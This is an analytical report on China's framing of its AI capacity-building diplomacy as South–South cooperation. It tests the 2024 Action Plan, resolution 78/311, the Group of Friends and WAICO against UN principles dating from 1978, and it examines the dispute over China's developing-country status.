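# South–South Cooperation as China's Frame for Global AI Capacity-Building

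## South–South cooperation at the United Nations, and China's claim to practise it

South–South cooperation is the exchange of knowledge, skills, resources and technology between developing countries, which act as partners rather than as donor and recipient. It is usually contrasted with North–South cooperation, in which developed countries provide development assistance to developing countries. In triangular cooperation, developing countries work together with money or expertise from a developed country or an international organization. The "Global South" is a loose political name for the developing countries, with no agreed list of members.

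China's government has classed its foreign aid as South–South cooperation since at least 2011. In September 2024, it extended the description to AI capacity-building when it announced the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All. AI capacity-building means helping a country gain the skills, data, computing power, institutions and rules it needs to use, build and govern artificial intelligence. UN member states set out what they expect of South–South cooperation at conferences in Buenos Aires in 1978, Nairobi in 2009 and Buenos Aires again in 2019.

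### The setting of 1978

The ideas behind South–South cooperation are older than the UN texts on it. In 1955, Asian and African governments met at Bandung, in Indonesia, and endorsed self-determination, collective self-reliance, solidarity, mutual benefit and respect for sovereignty. According to *A historical perspective on South-South co-operation*, a study that draws on UN archives, China's delegation urged the others to leave individual political issues aside and work on economic and cultural ties. Decolonization then brought many new states into the UN. In 1964, at the first UN Conference on Trade and Development, the developing countries formed the Group of 77, through which they still negotiate at the UN.

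The bloc's main project was the New International Economic Order, which the General Assembly endorsed in two resolutions on 1 May 1974. Its backers wanted to change the political and commercial rules of the world economy so that poorer states could industrialize without depending on richer ones. The industrialized states opposed it, as Ojeda Medina (2018) recounts in *Releyendo el Plan de Acción de Buenos Aires*, which rereads the 1978 plan in its political context.

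Technical cooperation among developing countries (TCDC), the UN's earlier name for what became South–South cooperation, was a lower priority. The Group of 77 and the Non-Aligned Movement, the states outside the Cold War blocs, put trade talks with the North first. But there was a practical case for TCDC. By the early 1970s, Ojeda Medina writes, aid was falling short of what developing countries needed for growth, and technology from industrialized countries often did not suit local conditions. In December 1972 the General Assembly asked the UN Development Programme, the UN's main funder of technical assistance, to have a working group study how developing countries could share what they knew. Six years of committees and regional meetings followed.

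Delegations from 138 states, including China, the United States and the Soviet Union, met in Buenos Aires from 30 August to 12 September 1978 and adopted a plan of action by consensus. That autumn, in the UN General Assembly's economic committee, Pakistan's delegate proposed "triangular co-operation" to add a northern dimension to "south-south co-operation" (*Summary Record of the 42nd Meeting*, 1978). The UN itself did not adopt the name "South–South cooperation" until 2003.

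### Five tests from the Buenos Aires Plan

The plan (United Nations, 1978) contains 38 recommendations: fourteen for governments at home, eight for regional and interregional bodies, and sixteen for the UN system and the world at large. It deals with how developing countries "create, acquire, adapt, transfer and pool knowledge and experience". Governments were to organize the work, and private firms could take part within government policy.

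Five of its provisions can be used to test any project that a government presents as South–South cooperation. Their exact wording matters because the delegates wrote them as aims and recommendations rather than as a checklist.

1. The project builds self-reliance (paragraph 15). This comes first among nine objectives. Developing countries should grow better able to find their own solutions to their own problems, and should pool their resources so as to become self-reliant as a group. In paragraph 26 the delegates spelled out what this meant for technology: national technology plans, data banks, home-grown research, and stronger laboratories and design capacity. Training people to operate an imported system would go only part of the way.

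2. The project respects sovereignty and non-interference (paragraph 13). The delegates required "strict observance" of both, along with economic independence and equal rights. They applied the rule to cooperation "among all countries", so it binds a northern donor just as much and does not by itself mark a project as South–South.

3. Developing countries carry the main cost and keep control of decisions (paragraph 65). Financing is "primarily the responsibility of developing countries themselves". Developed countries and the UN should help, but without taking over the decisions. The drafters had northern money in mind, and they left a gap. Where one large developing country pays and a small one receives, "the developing countries" have kept control between them, even if the small one decided very little.

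4. The project uses local expertise first (paragraph 55). Governments should make "the greatest possible use of local capabilities", including local consultancy firms. Only where these are missing or not good enough does the option arise of turning to another developing country, with an eye to quality, cost and delivery times. In Kenya, then, a capable Kenyan firm comes before a Chinese one.

5. The project does not replace what developed countries owe (paragraphs 6 and 8). More cooperation within the South "in no way reduces the responsibility of developed countries", above all the responsibility to increase aid. Developed countries should also go on transferring the advanced technologies in which they hold clear advantages.

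The gap in the third test would not have troubled everyone in 1978. Bangladesh's delegate described a process in which each developing country was "a recipient and a donor at the same time". If every country both gives and receives, it hardly matters which one controls the money. The description fits less well when one partner's economy is many times the size of the other's.

The details of the fifth test are also weaker than its principle. In paragraph 60, the delegates asked developed countries for voluntary contributions and faster "untying" of aid, which means dropping the requirement that recipients spend the money on the donor's goods. They made no matching request of developing countries that give aid. The closest provision is the local-first rule in paragraph 55.

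The plan also did not provide for anyone to check a government's projects against it. Paragraph 62 set up a high-level meeting of states, to be held in 1980, 1981 and every two years after that, but the meeting was to review the tasks of the UN development system. The General Assembly endorsed the plan on 19 December 1978, in resolution 33/134, and it has remained a set of recommendations.

### What Nairobi and BAPA+40 changed

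Governments met in Nairobi from 1 to 3 December 2009 and reaffirmed the 1978 plan. Their outcome document, in the conference report of the United Nations (2009), repeats the commitment to national and collective self-reliance and the rules on sovereignty and non-interference. Two of the principles it adds matter for China: "national ownership", and "non-conditionality", the rule that help comes without policy demands. National ownership partly closes the gap in the 1978 rule on control, since it puts the country that receives a project in charge of it.

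The Nairobi text also says, as the 1978 plan did not, that South–South cooperation "should not be seen as official development assistance". Official development assistance is government aid that meets the definition of the Development Assistance Committee, a group of mostly Western donors within the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) who report their aid to the committee under common rules. In Nairobi the developing countries won agreement that their own cooperation belonged in another category. In the same paragraph, governments accepted that they should increase "mutual accountability and transparency" and that the impact of their work should be assessed, but they left the method to "country-led systems".

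The second Buenos Aires conference (BAPA+40), held from 20 to 22 March 2019, marked forty years of the Buenos Aires Plan of Action. The UN General Assembly's *Buenos Aires outcome document of the second High-level United Nations Conference* (2019) repeats the Nairobi principles almost word for word and adds that South–South cooperation is voluntary and "demand driven". The General Assembly adopted it without a vote on 15 April 2019. It is also the first of these texts to mention artificial intelligence. Paragraph 30 encourages governments to commission studies and hold talks on how developing countries, individually and together, can manage AI, big data and robotics.

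The 2019 text meets the five tests unevenly. It keeps self-reliance and the statement that South–South cooperation complements rather than replaces North–South cooperation, and its sovereignty rule is longer. But governments no longer wrote that developing countries should be the main funders; they wanted money "from all sources", including private and international ones. They also wrote of building up local capabilities "where appropriate", without the 1978 instruction to hire at home first. Both older provisions still stand in the sense that the 2019 conference reaffirmed the resolution behind the 1978 plan, but a government can avoid them by quoting only the newer text.

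The definition of South–South cooperation is even vaguer. According to paragraph 7, it takes place "among countries of the South", in fields "including but not limited to" the economic, social, cultural, environmental and technical. The document does not list those countries or set a rule for when a country stops being one of them. Paragraph 18 includes trade, investment and infrastructure as well as training, and technology moves "on mutually agreed terms", which could mean a sale or a gift. In 1978 the subject had been technical cooperation, with economic cooperation treated as closely related. By 2019 a commercial loan for a data centre could qualify, provided both parties were developing countries.

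The conference did not produce a common reporting standard either. Governments invited "interested developing countries" to discuss "non-binding voluntary methodologies" for measuring their cooperation, and noted that some had already built their own. This was partly a matter of principle, because many southern governments regard the donors' committee and its categories as part of the hierarchy they want to leave behind. *A historical perspective on South-South co-operation* traces how the newer donors have resisted the committee's attempts at coordination since the 1990s and preferred UN principles. As a result, two governments can both report "South–South cooperation" while counting quite different things.

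### How China came to class its aid as South–South

Premier Zhou Enlai presented China's own rules for aid in Ghana in January 1964, fourteen years before the Buenos Aires Plan, while touring ten African countries. The motive was partly strategic. The Soviet Union had withdrawn its aid to China after the two countries fell out, and the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, describes China's turn to Africa as a consequence of that break. Zhou himself, according to China's Foreign Ministry, compared the relationship to poor friends in one boat, pulling the oars together.

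Several of the eight principles closely resemble the 1978 text. The Chinese Government (1964) promised to respect the sovereignty of recipients and attach no conditions. It said its purpose was to set them on "the road of self-reliance", not to make them dependent on China, and it promised to ensure that local staff fully mastered any technique it taught. Chinese experts were to live at the same standard as local ones. But from the start, there was a tension between teaching independence and selling Chinese equipment. Under the sixth principle, China would supply equipment "of its own manufacture at international market prices", which is close to the tied aid that the 1978 delegates wanted developed countries to give up, and is hard to reconcile with a rule of using local expertise first.

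China also co-sponsored the General Assembly's draft resolution on the Buenos Aires conference, which Tunisia introduced for the Group of 77 on 21 November 1978. The UN General Assembly record lists China separately from the Group, together with Finland, the Netherlands, Portugal, Spain and Turkey. Several of these co-sponsors were European states outside the global South. Co-sponsorship shows that China backed the plan, but not that Beijing already thought of its own aid as an example of it.

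By 2011, the Chinese government had issued its first white paper on foreign aid, which classed that aid as South–South cooperation, a form of mutual help between developing countries, according to *China's foreign aid serves South-South co-op* (2011), a report by the state news agency Xinhua. The second white paper, *China's Foreign Aid* (2014), from China's State Council Information Office, did the same. China's claim had some outside recognition by 2009, when the Nairobi document listed the Forum on China–Africa Cooperation, China's regular summit with African governments, among its examples of South–South initiatives.

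The fullest statement of this claim is the third white paper, *China's International Development Cooperation in the New Era* (2021), also from China's State Council Information Office. Its title replaces "foreign aid" with "international development cooperation", which The Asia Foundation, an American non-profit, reads as placing all of China's aid within South–South cooperation. The paper argues that China is still the world's largest developing economy, so its help is mutual assistance between developing countries and therefore "essentially different from North-South cooperation". This argument depends on China's status as a developing country, which other governments dispute.

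The principles in the white paper closely match the UN texts. In it, China pledges not to interfere, attach political strings or impose its will, and says recipient countries should propose, agree to and lead the projects. It also promises to train local technicians so that partners can develop independently. From 2013 to 2018, China allocated 270.2 billion yuan (roughly US$40 billion), of which 47.3 percent was grants, 4.2 percent interest-free loans and 48.5 percent concessional loans, which have easier terms than market loans. The money went to 122 countries, eight of them in Europe, and to 20 international organizations. China also trained about 200,000 people in more than 7,000 courses and seminars. The 1978 plan aimed for countries to be able to do the work afterwards without their teachers, which is harder to measure than attendance.

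China undertook 423 "complete projects" in the same years, mostly public buildings and infrastructure. These traditionally follow a turnkey model, in which the Chinese side builds the project and hands it over. In some countries China piloted another model, supplying funds and technical help while the recipient took charge of the survey, design, construction and management. The pilot comes much closer to meeting the tests on control and local expertise. The turnkey model appeals to a government that wants a hospital soon, but it leaves local engineers with less to do. Part of the concessional lending paid for machinery and complete sets of equipment, echoing Zhou's sixth principle.

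Only a small part of China's aid carries the UN's term in its name. Xi Jinping announced this part, the South–South Cooperation Assistance Fund, at a UN summit in September 2015 with US$2 billion, and promised another US$1 billion in May 2017. By the end of 2019, the fund had launched 82 projects with 14 international organizations, including the World Food Programme and the World Health Organization. Because such organizations take part, much of the fund's work is closer to what the UN calls triangular cooperation. The fund's listed priorities include food, health, disaster relief, education and trade, but not digital technology.

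In June 2022, Xi (2022) told a meeting of world leaders in his speech *Forging High-quality Partnership For a New Era of Global Development* that China would turn the fund into the Global Development and South–South Cooperation Fund and add US$1 billion to the US$3 billion already committed. A few days later, China's Foreign Ministry (2022) explained the upgrade as a way to put more into global development cooperation. The US$4 billion total is the amount pledged and may differ from the amount spent.

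### What China gains from the label

In the same speech, Xi drew a distinction that gives China a political advantage: "Developed countries need to fulfill obligations, developing countries need to deepen cooperation." The UN texts support this distinction. The 1978 plan refers to the responsibility of developed countries, while the 2019 document describes South–South cooperation as voluntary. As long as China counts itself as a developing country, it can give a great deal and take credit for it without accepting a duty to give any particular amount. The 2021 white paper refers only to responsibilities "commensurate with its development level and capacity", both of which China assesses for itself.

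The label also helps China with reporting, though less directly. China does not belong to the OECD donors' committee, so the committee's rules would not bind it whatever it called its cooperation. But the UN texts give China a reason for staying outside that other governments have already accepted. If South–South cooperation is not official development assistance, asking China to report it as such looks like a category mistake.

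China did not invent this arrangement. The Nairobi document's list of South–South initiatives also includes programmes run by India, Brazil, Cuba and Nigeria, and governments that had spent decades under conditions set by northern countries had their own reasons to want a separate category. Recipients may well prefer a partner that does not ask how they govern. But China's programme raises the question of scale in a way that India's or Nigeria's does not, and the exemptions suit a large lender better than a small borrower that wants to compare terms.

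The South–South label does not excuse secrecy either, since the Nairobi and BAPA+40 documents both call for more transparency. China has gradually become more open, publishing three white papers on its aid in ten years. Devpolicy's *Insights on China's 2021 white paper on international development cooperation* (2021) describes the first two as largely a response to international calls for openness. In the third, China promised a modern statistical system for its aid and "impartial and independent project evaluations". The Center for Global Development, a think tank that studies aid, welcomed both promises but thought the white paper's claim that all projects achieve good results was unlikely to be true of any provider.

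## How the 2024 AI Action Plan is worded, and whether China counts as a developing country

Foreign Minister Wang Yi announced the plan on 25 September 2024, at a meeting that China and Zambia hosted at UN headquarters in New York. In July the General Assembly had adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on AI capacity-building, and the plan was China's offer to help carry it out. In *Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide*, Wang (2024) described China as "an important player in global AI development". China's Foreign Ministry published the plan's full text two days after the announcement. In October, China's UN ambassador sent it to the Secretary-General. The United Nations then circulated it to all member states as a General Assembly document, but they did not vote on it.

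### Five goals, ten actions and one number

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All* (2024) has two parts. In the first, China proposes five goals for the world, and in the second it lists what it offers to do itself. The five goals are to connect AI and digital infrastructure, apply AI across the economy, teach people about AI and train specialists, make data more secure and diverse, and keep AI safe and controllable. The safety goal includes common standards for assessing risk, which governments would set under the UN with the interests of developing countries in mind.

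| Action | What China offers | Verb |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI infrastructure and joint laboratories | "ready to" |
| 2 | Work on AI models, their use in health care, farming, education and industry, and supply chains | "ready to" |
| 3 | AI for green development, climate and biodiversity | "ready to" |
| 4 | An international platform for capacity-building, exchanges between companies, open-source communities | "ready to" |
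| 5 | Short and medium-term training, shared teaching resources | "will" |
| 6 | Human resources cooperation, with ten workshops and seminars by the end of 2025 | "ready to" for the cooperation, "will" for the workshops |
| 7 | Public understanding of AI, with attention to women and children | "ready to" |
| 8 | Language and data resources, and work against discrimination | "ready to" |
| 9 | Data infrastructure and fair use of data | "ready to" |
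| 10 | Exchanges on AI policy, testing, certification and regulation | "ready to" |

"Ready to" translates the Chinese *yuan*, which means "willing to". By saying it is ready to build joint laboratories, China invites requests for them but does not promise to build any. It uses the firmer "will" in only two actions. In the fifth, it commits to holding training programmes but gives no date or number of places. The sixth contains the plan's only figure, the ten workshops and seminars. The Chinese original, which China (2025) included in a submission to the UN's commission on science and technology, shows that these ten are in addition to a first workshop in Shanghai in September 2024.

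Wang made the offer sound firmer than it is. In his speech, China "will take 10 major actions", but in the plan's text it is mostly willing to discuss them. The plan also has no budget, list of partner countries or arrangement for reporting progress.

An outsider can check whether China held ten workshops, but very little else in the plan. This vagueness can reasonably be defended, because the 2019 UN outcome document says South–South cooperation should be "demand driven", and a provider that fixed every project in advance would break one of the principles it invokes. But China could have set aside a sum of money, or promised to answer requests within a year, and still let its partners choose the projects.

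### What the plan takes from the UN texts

The term "South-South" appears only twice in the plan, in the opening paragraph and in the first action, both times between "North-South" and "triangular". This grouping is a standard UN formula. Target 17.9 of the 2030 Agenda, the development goals that UN members adopted in 2015, calls for capacity-building "including through North-South, South-South and triangular cooperation", and the plan's first action repeats those words exactly.

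The formula lets China offer to work with countries such as Germany and Ghana under one plan, and it leaves room for UN agencies. It also means that China did not present the plan as South–South cooperation alone. Readers cannot tell from the text which of the ten actions belongs under which heading.

"Fellow developing countries" is much more prominent, occurring ten times across nine of the ten actions. The exception is the second action, on models and supply chains, where China does not single out developing countries. The word "fellow" includes China in the group it is offering to help. Without that membership, the offer would be ordinary aid from a richer country to a poorer one.

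The word "fellow" appears only in the English version. The Chinese version says "developing countries", though the drafters could just as easily have written "other developing countries". Wang's speech shows the same difference. The ministry's English version uses "fellow" four times, while an independent translation in Geopolitechs' *Chinese Foreign Minister at UN* uses phrases such as "particularly developing nations". China does not claim developing-country status only to foreigners, since its aid white papers make the claim in Chinese. Still, someone at the ministry seems to have wanted English readers to notice the claim.

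The "Global South" appears three times in the plan, always as the party that needs help. In the fifth and sixth actions, China likewise teaches developing countries. The Chinese text of the sixth action even refers to "aid cooperation" (*yuanzhu hezuo*), using the word for aid that Beijing had dropped from the title of its 2021 white paper.

China adopted the UN principles selectively. The plan's first listed principle, "sovereign equality", partly covers the 1978 rule on sovereignty. The plan also keeps a role for developed countries by calling on "all parties" to invest more. But it does not mention self-reliance. The closest wording is about helping the Global South to "truly access AI", which a country can do by renting a foreign model. Joint laboratories and data infrastructure could build the local capacity that the 1978 delegates had in mind, depending on who runs them and who owns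 the results.

The Action Plan also omits non-interference, non-conditionality, national ownership and any preference for local experts. China had addressed some of these points in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, which it reprinted in the same submission. The Initiative called for respecting other countries' sovereignty and laws when supplying them with AI, and opposed using AI to interfere in their internal affairs.

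In *AI Within the Cognitive Cage of the "Official" (士)*, the legal scholar Larry Catá Backer (2025) takes a harsher view of the plan's design, finding a North–South axis and a South–South axis with China at the core of the whole system. The list of actions gives this some support, since China is a party to all ten. Backer also treats the words "ready to work with other countries" as proof that China means to lead, but almost any government would use such words in an offer of help.

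### From "fellow developing countries" to "leading countries"

Neither "South-South" nor "fellow" appears in three of China's most prominent statements on AI since then. The earliest is the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), which a government-backed AI conference in Shanghai issued in July 2025. Its twelfth point encourages "leading countries in AI" to support developing ones through infrastructure, joint laboratories, training and shared data sets. China had offered most of these in 2024, so it presumably counts itself among the leaders. But the wording would also cover the United States, and Beijing may have wanted to remind Washington of its obligations as much as to promote itself.

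The second statement, the *AI+ International Cooperation Initiative* from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025), dates from September 2025 and is about using AI in public services, science, industry, culture and education. It mentions the Global South once and never mentions developing countries.

Xi Jinping went furthest in July 2026, when he described China in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026) as "a responsible major country" committed to providing "international public goods" in AI. In the more direct Chinese version, China aims to be a "provider" (*tigongzhe*) of these goods. Xi also called for helping "Global South countries" build capacity and presented the new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization as China's response to those countries' call.

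The phrase "public goods" suits a country that wants to give without being called a donor. In economics, a public good is something everyone can use without leaving less for others. A freely downloadable AI model comes close to that, but a place on a training course does not, because somebody has to decide who gets it.

Chinese academics have also begun to treat China as separate from both the West and the Global South. *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, has a part called "China's Role in Global North–South Cooperation", a title that does not make clear whether China belongs to the North or the South. The report's survey of national AI policies covers China first, then the United States and other Western countries, and then "countries across the Global South", such as India, Brazil and Malaysia.

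The team's recommendations are nevertheless close to the 1978 idea of self-reliance. The team wants cooperation to move from "technology transfer" to "capacity co-building", and warns against new forms of technological dependency. A second report from Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance recommends clauses against lock-in, so that recipients can change suppliers. It also bases inclusive governance on "capability provision" rather than "seats at the table". This requires a provider, so even a programme for independence can start from an unequal relationship.

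China's earlier statements make the apparent shift from partnership among equals to provision by a leader less clear. In the 2023 initiative, China had already called for efforts to "provide assistance to developing countries". On 3 September 2024, three weeks before Wang's speech, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson described AI support for developing countries as one of the "global public goods" that China would continue to provide, according to CGTN's *China pledges support for AI development and global cooperation* (2024). Another spokesperson, in the translation by Geopolitechs, said the 2024 plan reflected China's "leadership role".

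The documents also had different purposes. The word "fellow" suited the 2024 plan, which was a Chinese offer to particular countries, but would have been out of place in the 2025 texts, which appealed to the whole world. China has also kept the language of equality. *UN Group of Friends reiterates AI commitment* (Zhang, 2025) reports that in May 2025 China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, was still promising to protect the right of developing countries to develop and use AI. Xi, too, wanted AI development to be a "symphony" and not one country's solo performance.

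There is little evidence that China's policy changed. China offered to provide things to developing countries from the beginning, but the language that presented this as help between peers has faded, at least in its main statements. Tao (2025), in *South-South cooperation*, an analysis for the consultancy Sinolytics, still calls South–South cooperation the cornerstone of China's AI governance strategy. The analysis relies mainly on the 2023 initiative and the July 2025 plan, neither of which uses the term. Tao may be right about the strategy, since both texts promote support for developing countries, but the label in this case is Tao's.

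### The dispute over China's status

If China is not a developing country, then the word "fellow" is wrong and its AI programme is not South–South cooperation. No authority can settle the question for every purpose. The UN's texts on South–South cooperation have no membership list, and the World Trade Organization (WTO), where governments have fought hardest over the question, has no legal definition. Lenk explains in *China renounces special and differential treatment as a developing country*, written for Sweden's National Board of Trade, that WTO members declare their own status. Members that declare themselves developing countries get access to "special and differential treatment", which includes lighter commitments and more time to meet them.

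China's claim to be a developing country is disputed partly because it has the world's second-largest economy. AP's *China gives up developing-country benefits to boost WTO* notes that China has increasingly become a source of loans and technical help for other countries' roads, railways and dams. It is also one of the two leading AI powers. American politicians of both parties reject the label. In March 2023, the House of Representatives voted 415 to 0 for a bill to strip China of it in international organizations, according to Responsible Statecraft's *US legislators strip China of 'developing nation' status* (2023). BillTrack50's *US HRes687* (2025) records a September 2025 House resolution with the same aim at the UN.

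The United States has an interest in this argument because it wants China to accept heavier trade obligations, but other governments also favour objective criteria over self-declaration. *MC14 in Yaoundé* (Naidu, 2026), a survey of governments' proposals for WTO reform, lists the European Union, the United Kingdom and Paraguay among them. Paraguay complains that the present system creates new inequalities between developing countries with very different capacities.

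China's best evidence that it is a developing country is its income per head, which is still far below that of the United States. In July 2026, the World Bank put the threshold for high-income countries at $14,375 a year. China's figure was $14,230, about one percent short, according to an Our World in Data note that Human Progress republished. That leaves China in the upper-middle-income group, which Viet Nam, Sri Lanka and the Philippines joined in the same update (World Bank, *Who moves up and why*, 2026).

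This argument may not hold much longer. In *High-income status seen around corner*, Zhou and Ouyang (2026) reported for China Daily that a senior economist at a Chinese state research institute expects the country to cross the high-income threshold within one or two years. The World Bank also groups countries by income alone and does not use these groups to decide who belongs to the Global South.

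Chinese officials have a second argument that does not depend on income. On 23 September 2025, Premier Li Qiang told a meeting in New York that China, "as a responsible major developing country", would seek no new special and differential treatment in current or future WTO negotiations. China presented its AI+ initiative at the same meeting. The next day, the trade negotiator Li Chenggang said that China would keep its "status and identity" as a developing country. He added that it had always been a member of the Global South and would always stand with other developing countries. CCPIT's *China won't seek special treatment in WTO pacts* (2025), a China Daily article on the site of a state trade-promotion body, reports both statements. AP quotes a Chinese official saying that China "will always be a developing country".

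China's claim that it will "always" be a developing country is political, because it doesn't depend on China's income. "Developing" here describes China's history and its allies. That history is substantial, from Bandung in 1955 to China's support for the Buenos Aires conference in 1978, and this kind of allegiance counts in UN diplomacy. But it is weak evidence that China and a low-income country meet as equals when they negotiate over a data centre.

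The 2025 announcement was a real but limited concession. Lenk writes that China can no longer demand less stringent obligations in new agreements. However, the pledge covered only "new" treatment and left existing rights unchanged. Fortune (2025) reported that it removed an obstacle to agreement with the United States on WTO reform. But in a March 2026 report, American officials described the pledge as answering calls for reform only "on the surface", according to Asia Business Daily's *"Korea Still Considers Itself a Developing Country"*. In congressional testimony that month, Shaw (2026) complained that China "still continues to call itself a developing country".

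At the WTO's ministerial conference in Cameroon in late March, China opposed "external criteria" for deciding which members get special treatment, according to participants' accounts reported in Kanth's *MC14* (2026). Down To Earth's *WTO MC14* reports that the draft declaration on reform put off substantive recommendations until the next conference.

Naidu records that the African Group rejects forced "graduation" from developing-country status based on income, because average income does not capture weaknesses such as dependence on a few commodities. This position helps China, but the reasoning fits Zambia much better than China, which has the world's largest manufacturing sector. The group of African, Caribbean and Pacific states welcomes voluntary opt-outs like China's and expects larger economies to show greater responsibility. Many of the countries that China calls fellow developing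 countries therefore want to keep the category open while recognizing the differences among its members.

Neither "developed" nor "developing" describes China well. Our World in Data, in a note republished by Human Progress, finds China comparable to high-income countries in many respects. China spends a larger share of its economy on research than many European countries do and is a global leader in AI. But its output per hour of work is still much lower than in rich countries, which is typical of a middle-income economy. Average income is a reasonable guide for tariffs or climate finance, but for AI capacity-building the relevant gap is in chips, models and engineers, where China is much closer to the United States than to the countries it trains.

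If the World Bank classifies China as a high-income country when it next revises its income groups in July 2027, no UN text on South–South cooperation would require China to stop using the phrase "fellow developing countries". South Korea gave up special treatment at the WTO years ago and has sat on the OECD's donors' committee since 2010, but the American report that Asia Business Daily describes still lists it among the countries that consider themselves developing.

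## The UN resolution, the Group of Friends and the World AI Cooperation Organization

China needs enough governments to join what it organizes, even if some governments do not accept that it is a developing country. Since 2024 it has invited governments to sponsor a General Assembly resolution, take part in an informal group at the UN and, most recently, sign a treaty. Each step requires a greater commitment than the last, and fewer governments have taken it.

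### Resolution 78/311

The UN General Assembly adopted *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* without a vote on 1 July 2024. The resolution mentions South–South cooperation only once, in its first paragraph, where governments resolve to close the gaps in AI between and within countries, "including through North-South, South-South and triangular cooperation". China used the same stock phrase in its own plan that September.

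The fifth paragraph encourages "developed countries and those developing countries in a position to do so" to offer training, technical help, joint research laboratories, AI centres and technology "on mutually agreed terms". The second category suits China because a country in it can provide help and still count as developing.

The UN resolution does not mention self-reliance, sovereignty or non-interference. The nearest equivalent is its repeated reference to developing countries' own "needs, policies and priorities", which is similar to the Nairobi principle of national ownership. The resolution also repeatedly calls for respect for human rights, and it does not cover military uses of AI.

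The United States supported the resolution even though one paragraph was useful to China in a separate dispute over American investment restrictions. That paragraph calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. On the day the UN adopted the resolution without a vote, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, attacked a proposed American rule restricting investment in Chinese AI and chips, and said such measures did not foster an inclusive business environment, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*.

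Wang Yi put the number of co-sponsors at 143. China Daily's *China-proposed group to boost AI cooperation* gives the same figure and includes the United States. *The United Nations Call to Enhance International Cooperation for Capacity-Building* (Correa, 2024) mentions only "over 27 developing countries". Correa, who heads the South Centre, a think tank of developing countries, cites the draft, so the lower figure probably covers only the first sponsors.

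The resolution won such wide support partly because General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding and this one created no fund. In it, the Assembly asks UN agencies to help "within their respective mandates and resources", and asks the Secretary-General for a report on the same basis. Correa lists the gap in resources between countries among the main obstacles to carrying out the resolution, and thinks closing that gap would take substantial investment.

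The United States had led the first UN resolution on AI, which the Assembly adopted on 21 March 2024 with 123 co-sponsors, including China. Like the Chinese resolution, it passed by consensus and is not binding. ABC News describes the American text as more concerned with how governments should manage AI, by protecting personal data, safeguarding human rights and monitoring for risks. Fu called the two complementary, the American one "more general" and the Chinese one about capacity-building. That seems fair, since the Chinese text reaffirms the American one in its preamble and each government sponsored the other's resolution. But because the Chinese resolution was about capacity-building, it gave China a UN mandate to cite when it started offering help.

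### An informal group with two chairs

At the UN, a "group of friends" is a loose circle of states interested in the same subject. It has no treaty, no votes and no budget of its own, and taking part requires little more than a diplomat's time. Wang proposed this one in September 2024, at a meeting on AI capacity-building co-hosted by China and Zambia. UN Web TV's *High-level Meeting on International Cooperation on Capacity-building of Artificial Intelligence* describes the meeting as a way to help states understand AI and share its benefits.

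The Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-building first met in New York on 3 December 2024. Representatives of more than 80 countries attended. China Daily names the United States, France and the United Kingdom among them, along with Egypt, Pakistan, Brazil, Ethiopia, Indonesia and Russia.

Attending the meeting does not make these countries members. A diplomat may go to a first meeting to show goodwill or to find out what a rival is planning. China's public accounts of the Group do not include a membership list, so only the two co-chairs are clearly members. Fu has referred to workshop participants from "member states", but this could mean members of the Group or of the UN.

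In April 2025, China and Zambia sent questionnaires to the wider UN membership and to international organizations, asking what they wanted from the Group. At a side event the following month, Fu (2025) said in *Opening Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong* that "a lot of feedback" had come in and that China would hold regular activities based on it. Asking first is how "demand driven" cooperation should work, but Fu did not say what countries had asked for, so it is hard to tell whether the later activities matched their requests.

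By the meeting on 5 May 2026, the Group had held four open meetings, as well as workshops in China. Fu (2026), in *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*, said that the Group had grown "from strength to strength" and had strengthened "South-South and triangular cooperation". He also called China "a provider of public goods". Fu still used the old "South-South" label, which no longer appears in China's more prominent statements on AI.

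Attendance gives less support to the claim of growth. Fudan University's *Thematic Meeting of the Group of Friends on International Cooperation* (2026) reports more than 120 representatives from over 50 countries and international organizations, compared with more than 80 countries at the launch. Launches usually draw more participants than thematic meetings, so the lower figure may not mean that interest has fallen. Some of the programme also seems closer to China's strengths than to the needs of poorer members. For example, experts presented work on "deep-space computing", which is unlikely to be a priority for many finance ministries.

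### What Zambia brings and what it wants

Zambia co-chairs the Group's meetings and co-signed the questionnaire. If China ran the Group alone, it would look like a large power gathering client states. With an African co-chair that is one of the UN's least developed countries, the Group looks like the cooperation between developing countries that the UN texts describe.

Zambia's aims are harder to establish, because the accounts of its position come from Chinese institutions and outside observers, and no statement from the Zambian government was found. The accounts differ on who spoke for Zambia at the first meeting. China Daily names Emmanuel Pamu and Lingua Sinica's *China and Zambia Co-Host Inaugural Meeting of Group of Friends* names Prudence Kaoma, both as senior officials of the finance and planning ministry. Both report that Zambia hoped the Group would bridge the AI divide and support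 the UN's role in governing AI. In May 2026 Zambia's UN ambassador, Chola Milambo, asked for AI to serve "the developmental priorities of the Global South", according to Fudan University.

These aims are so general that almost any developing country could hold them. Zambia's choice to send a finance official to the launch may be significant, since it would fit a government interested mainly in investment and development planning. But none of these accounts mentions a project that Zambia proposed or a Chinese proposal that it changed. A co-chair could have real influence over the agenda that press releases don't mention, so this is weak evidence either way on the 1978 test of who controls decisions.

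Lingua Sinica is more suspicious of China's role. It interprets "fairness and inclusiveness" and "multilateralism", terms Fu used at the launch, as Chinese code for state-centred regulation, an alternative to norms based on individual rights or Western leadership. Beijing may well prefer such regulation, but the resolution that gives the Group its mandate requires respect for "human rights and fundamental freedoms", and a member concerned about those rights could cite it.

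### From a group to an organization

China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) reported that Premier Li Qiang had proposed a world AI cooperation organization in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. Representatives of 29 states signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) there on 16 July 2026. This agreement makes WAICO a very different kind of body from the Group of Friends. WAICO also differs from a network of AI training and research centres that the UN had helped to launch eleven days before the signing.

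| | Group of Friends | UN-backed network | WAICO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | None; informal | UN promotion; no treaty reported | Treaty between states |
| Seat | None; meets at the UN in New York | None reported; launched in Geneva | Shanghai |
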